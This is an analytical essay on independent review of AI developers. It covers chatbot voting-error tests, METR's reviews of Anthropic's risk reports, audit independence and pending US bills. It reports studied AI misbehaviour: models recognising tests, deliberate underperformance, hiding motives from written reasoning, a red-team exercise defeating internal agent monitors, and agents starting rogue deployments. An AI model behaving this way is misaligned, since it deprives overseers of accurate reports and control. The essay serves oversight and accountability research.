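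Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For one district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

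Anthropic disputed part of this, saying that part of the test used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website.

The objection is reasonable in principle. A chatbot's website may add instructions, web searches and links that the bare model lacks, so a test through the developer interface may not reflect what voters see on the website. Someone could easily settle this by putting the same 300 questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing the two error rates. With an error rate of one in three, the margin of error on 300 questions is about five percentage points, so the difference would be obvious if the website's safeguards halved the errors. If the rates were equal, Anthropic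 would have to explain why its election safeguards made no difference. People also use products that other companies build on the developer interface, so errors there matter too.

In a second test, Schaul and Duncan (2026) used a different method. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in *The Washington Post*, they had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots made significant errors, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships meant to supply reliable election information. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Two teams with different methods found serious problems, so the interface alone is unlikely to explain them.

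Tests like these work because anyone can look up the right answer and asking the question does no harm. Neither is true of questions about weapons, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test those. Even the election tests don't measure whether anyone at the company notices the bad answers. But outsiders could report a batch of errors to each company, ask the same questions again every day, and publish how long the corrections took. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, and outsiders could confirm this by repeating the October questions.

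## Whether outside reviewers can verify the claims

How much outside reviewers can establish about weapons, misaligned models or internal monitoring depends on what the developer shows them and lets them publish.

### Four kinds of outside review

People use "independent review" for at least four different activities:

| Activity | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | That the model can do something dangerous, or does misbehave | Whether better testing would have found more |
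| Reviewing a written argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence given | Whether the evidence is true and complete |
| Examining internal records | Whether the facts match the company's account | What the company didn't record or didn't show |
| Auditing with legal authority | The same, with penalties for hiding records | Dangers that no rule or standard covers |

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers shows how much a reviewer's access matters. Testers attacking the public product would have found a working classifier. Someone reviewing the argument in the February risk report would have found no mistake about the contractors' platforms, because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms. Someone with the server records could have noticed that the platforms had produced no flags. An auditor with legal authority could have demanded those records without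 an invitation.

Even a request for records can turn something up, as METR's request for transcripts did with Anthropic's fourth hacking incident.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an auditor had taken on trust. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole.

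Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at level 4, where verification is continuous. An auditor at level 2 who reports no sign of deception may therefore still have been deceived.

The proposal also sets conditions for independence:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies.
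- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, wait for a cooling-off period first.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria. Companies can correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also want to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of those assumptions stopped being true. If the public version of a report had to omit information, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would still get the full report.

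Three of the co-authors work at METR, which would probably gain work and influence if governments adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and METR's own reviews have not met several of them.

### METR's reviews of misalignment risk

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Of the 16 main claims it assessed, METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's chief objection was that a model might learn in training to act on a bad motive without ever writing it down.

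METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and the report changed as a result. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and a reviewer who accepted it would have passed the mistake on.

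METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to catch misrepresentations. It managed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Suppose one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong and would admit it. Interviewing one relevant employee at random would reveal the wrong answer 10% of the time, and interviewing fifteen would reveal it 79% of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

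An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Those fixes are a benefit of outside review, but a reader who sees only the final documents will think the company's first attempt was better than it was. In March 2026, METR addressed this by publishing reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and recommending the review of the version it had received first.

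In that review, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but it said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It suspected that Opus 4.6 had recognised some alignment tests as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no reviewer can have before a release.

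The next review of this subject was much harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

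That last doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods produce a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also produce a "low" result 70% of the time when the risk is high, that result should raise the reader's confidence only to 84%. If they did so only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the reader's confidence should rise to 97%.

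METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews, but on weaker grounds each time. In 2025 it thought the evidence was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. In March 2026 it relied partly on some weeks having passed without incident, and in October it relied mostly on the models' limitations. Limited ability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but it stops applying as models improve. The August report covered models as of 15 July, so it was 14 weeks out of date when the October review appeared, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

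### What reviewers learned about monitoring

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report. Examples in it that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own standard is that the public version should lead readers to a similar conclusion. The August report seems to have failed that standard on monitoring, and outsiders know this only because METR had read both versions.

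Reviewers can also test a developer's monitoring from inside the company. In March 2026, a METR researcher finished a three-week exercise at Anthropic, playing the role of a misbehaving model and trying to get past part of the company's monitoring of internal agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses and defeated some monitors with only modest effort. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans. According to METR's *Updates*, people from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found a number of new weaknesses.

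Such exercises provide better evidence than a review of the written argument, because the tester tries things that the monitors' designers hadn't thought of. They show that weaknesses exist but can't show how many remain. A second team starting from scratch could help estimate how many. If it mostly found the same weaknesses as the first, there would probably be few left, at least of the kind that such teams look for.

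### Four companies and a silent exit

In its early-2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' defences.

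The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report, which did not need the companies' approval. This was progress, because earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

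METR let any participating company leave without the public finding out, up to the point where the company approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had left after seeing its private report, the published document would look the same. A company with bad results has the most reason to leave, so this arrangement could make the industry look safer than it is. METR probably had to offer it to get four competitors to take part at all.

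METR disclosed other compromises. It held back some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected decisions like these. A company with poor monitoring also feels little pressure if readers can't tell which company it is. One commenter on METR's newsletter wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

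### Who can block a review, and who can redact it

The terms have changed from one review to the next:

| METR's review | What METR saw | Could a company stop publication? | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Anthropic checked the text first, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Early 2026, four companies | Best internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | No, but each could leave silently | Some supporting details |
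| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Yes | Nothing |
| November 2026, research speed | Internal data over eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews | METR could freely share its main conclusions | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review but removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the November review, in which METR had much more freedom. Reviewers who spend eleven weeks with internal data can reveal many more secrets than reviewers who read a single document, so a developer's right to redact matters more than its right to veto as access improves.

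The big change in access came on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The aim was to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

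Anthropic supplied the team with company equipment and desks, which helps protect the company's secrets, since reviewers with deep access are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

METR's assessment of research speed, published on 5 November, tested the new arrangement. It put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

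Anthropic's reason is partly commercial, but if the evidence described better ways of doing AI research, publishing it could also speed up the race that worries METR. Almost any good evidence about why a company's research has accelerated would also help its competitors, though, so the exception could cover nearly everything on this subject. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

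Cotra (2026) had warned against this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence instead and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists who don't gain from faster progress could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's November assessment still fell far short of this ideal, by Anthropic's choice.

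Anthropic could partly make up for the redactions by showing the redacted evidence to another evaluator, who would estimate the speed-up before hearing METR's estimate. If one team estimated a speed-up of 2 and the other 1.3, readers would learn that the answer depends heavily on who interprets the evidence. If both estimated 2, readers would have more reason to accept that figure without seeing the evidence.

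Even a heavily redacted review can correct the public record. METR's companion review did this by showing how close Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up was to a factor of two.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company and called on other developers to do the same. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that it is not.

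Gyges' most serious objection is that the reviewers are too close to those they review. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under an accountant's rules, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

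The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used this access mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

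METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on any single grant of that size. Whether its donors own part of Anthropic matters more than how much it has raised. A donor who owns shares could lose money because of a harsh review, even if that donor never contacts the reviewers.

METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, most of whom don't evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. A small team can learn a lot by checking a good sample, as financial auditors do, but it needs a complete list to sample from. Anthropic has twice discovered that its own lists were incomplete, once with the contractors' platforms and once with the cybersecurity tests.

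Finally, Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR's staff know this, and Gyges thinks they will avoid giving offence as a result. Anthropic could have signed a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers, which wouldn't have required a new law.

These facts show that the comparison with bank supervisors was a poor one, and METR had never claimed to provide that level of oversight. The facts don't show that Amodei was trying to sabotage real oversight, as Gyges goes on to allege.

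Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so METR won't be the only check. More evaluators would help with the shortage of staff, and a company would find it harder to dismiss a finding that several of them shared. However, Anthropic can still revoke access for all of them.

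METR's best defence is its record. It wrote in May that a report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October it published a harsher verdict, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But METR has never rejected Anthropic's overall rating of a risk, and in all five of its reviews of the company's risk reports it agreed that the risk was low or very low. An honest reviewer would agree if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer who felt free to criticise the reasoning but not the conclusion. These two explanations will be easier to tell apart the first time METR thinks that Anthropic should not have released a model. Readers can then see whether METR says so in public, and whether its staff still have their access a month later.

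### A review by Claude, and a power not used

The misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report ends with a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic was asking its own model to assess an argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A model can help reviewers by reading a long report in minutes and finding contradictions, missing steps and figures that don't match. People can then check each objection, so it doesn't matter whether the model was being honest. The model's approval is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model would have every reason to approve of an unsound argument. A model may also share the blind spots of the people who trained it, or accept another model's mistaken reasoning, as some of Anthropic's newer monitors did.

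Anthropic could measure how good such reviews are by planting errors in copies of a draft and counting how many Claude finds. It could also give the same draft to another company's model. Readers would then know whether a review that found no errors meant anything, though Claude would still not be an outside reviewer.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August report. The trustees may have thought it unnecessary, since Anthropic was already working with METR. But METR's reviews came out at least seven weeks after the report, too late to affect it. If the Trust had ordered a review in July, the reviewers might have told the board that the case against misalignment was "far from adequate" before the company published its rating. An unused power can still keep a company careful if managers believe that the trustees might use it, but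 that is harder to believe when the trustees never use it and never explain why.

### Auditors, bank supervisors and Congress

Each of the two professions that people compare with AI evaluators has something that METR lacks:

| | METR at Anthropic | Financial auditor | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Agreement with the company | The law requires an audit | The law |
| Who pays | Donors, with free model use from developers | The audited company | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees |
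| Can the company end it? | Yes | It can change auditors but must have one | No |
| What the public sees | A report with redactions | An opinion on published accounts | Usually little |
| Power over the company | Publicity | Can refuse to approve the accounts | Can order changes and impose penalties |

METR has some advantages over financial auditors and bank supervisors. Unlike a financial auditor, it takes no fee from the company it examines. Bank supervisors usually have to keep their findings confidential, so if AI evaluators followed the same rule, the public could learn less than it does now.

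Legal authority doesn't guarantee a good result either. Supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time. A regulator with the power to stop an AI release could be just as slow to use it, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous and a delay would cost billions.

Financial auditors have an easier task than AI auditors because they work to detailed standards and can ask a client's bank to confirm that the money is there. Cloud suppliers could similarly confirm how much computing power a developer had bought. But nobody outside the company can confirm that a model has no hidden aims, and as Cotra points out, scientists haven't agreed on how to measure this. An AI auditor today could check fairly reliably whether a developer ran the tests it reported, switched on the monitors it described and followed its own rules,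 but researchers don't yet know whether those measures are enough.

No American law yet puts evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

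Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Evaluators inside a company would be much less useful under such a rule, because the government might be unable to act on a serious problem they found.

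A company couldn't revoke government evaluators' access over an unwelcome finding, but using them wouldn't automatically solve the other problems. The government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom have friends at the companies or hope to work there later, so it would need the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose. It would also have to decide what the public may see. Congress could require evaluators to publish their conclusions with a list of the evidence they had to leave out, as METR did in November, and to give the full version to someone outside both the company and the agency.
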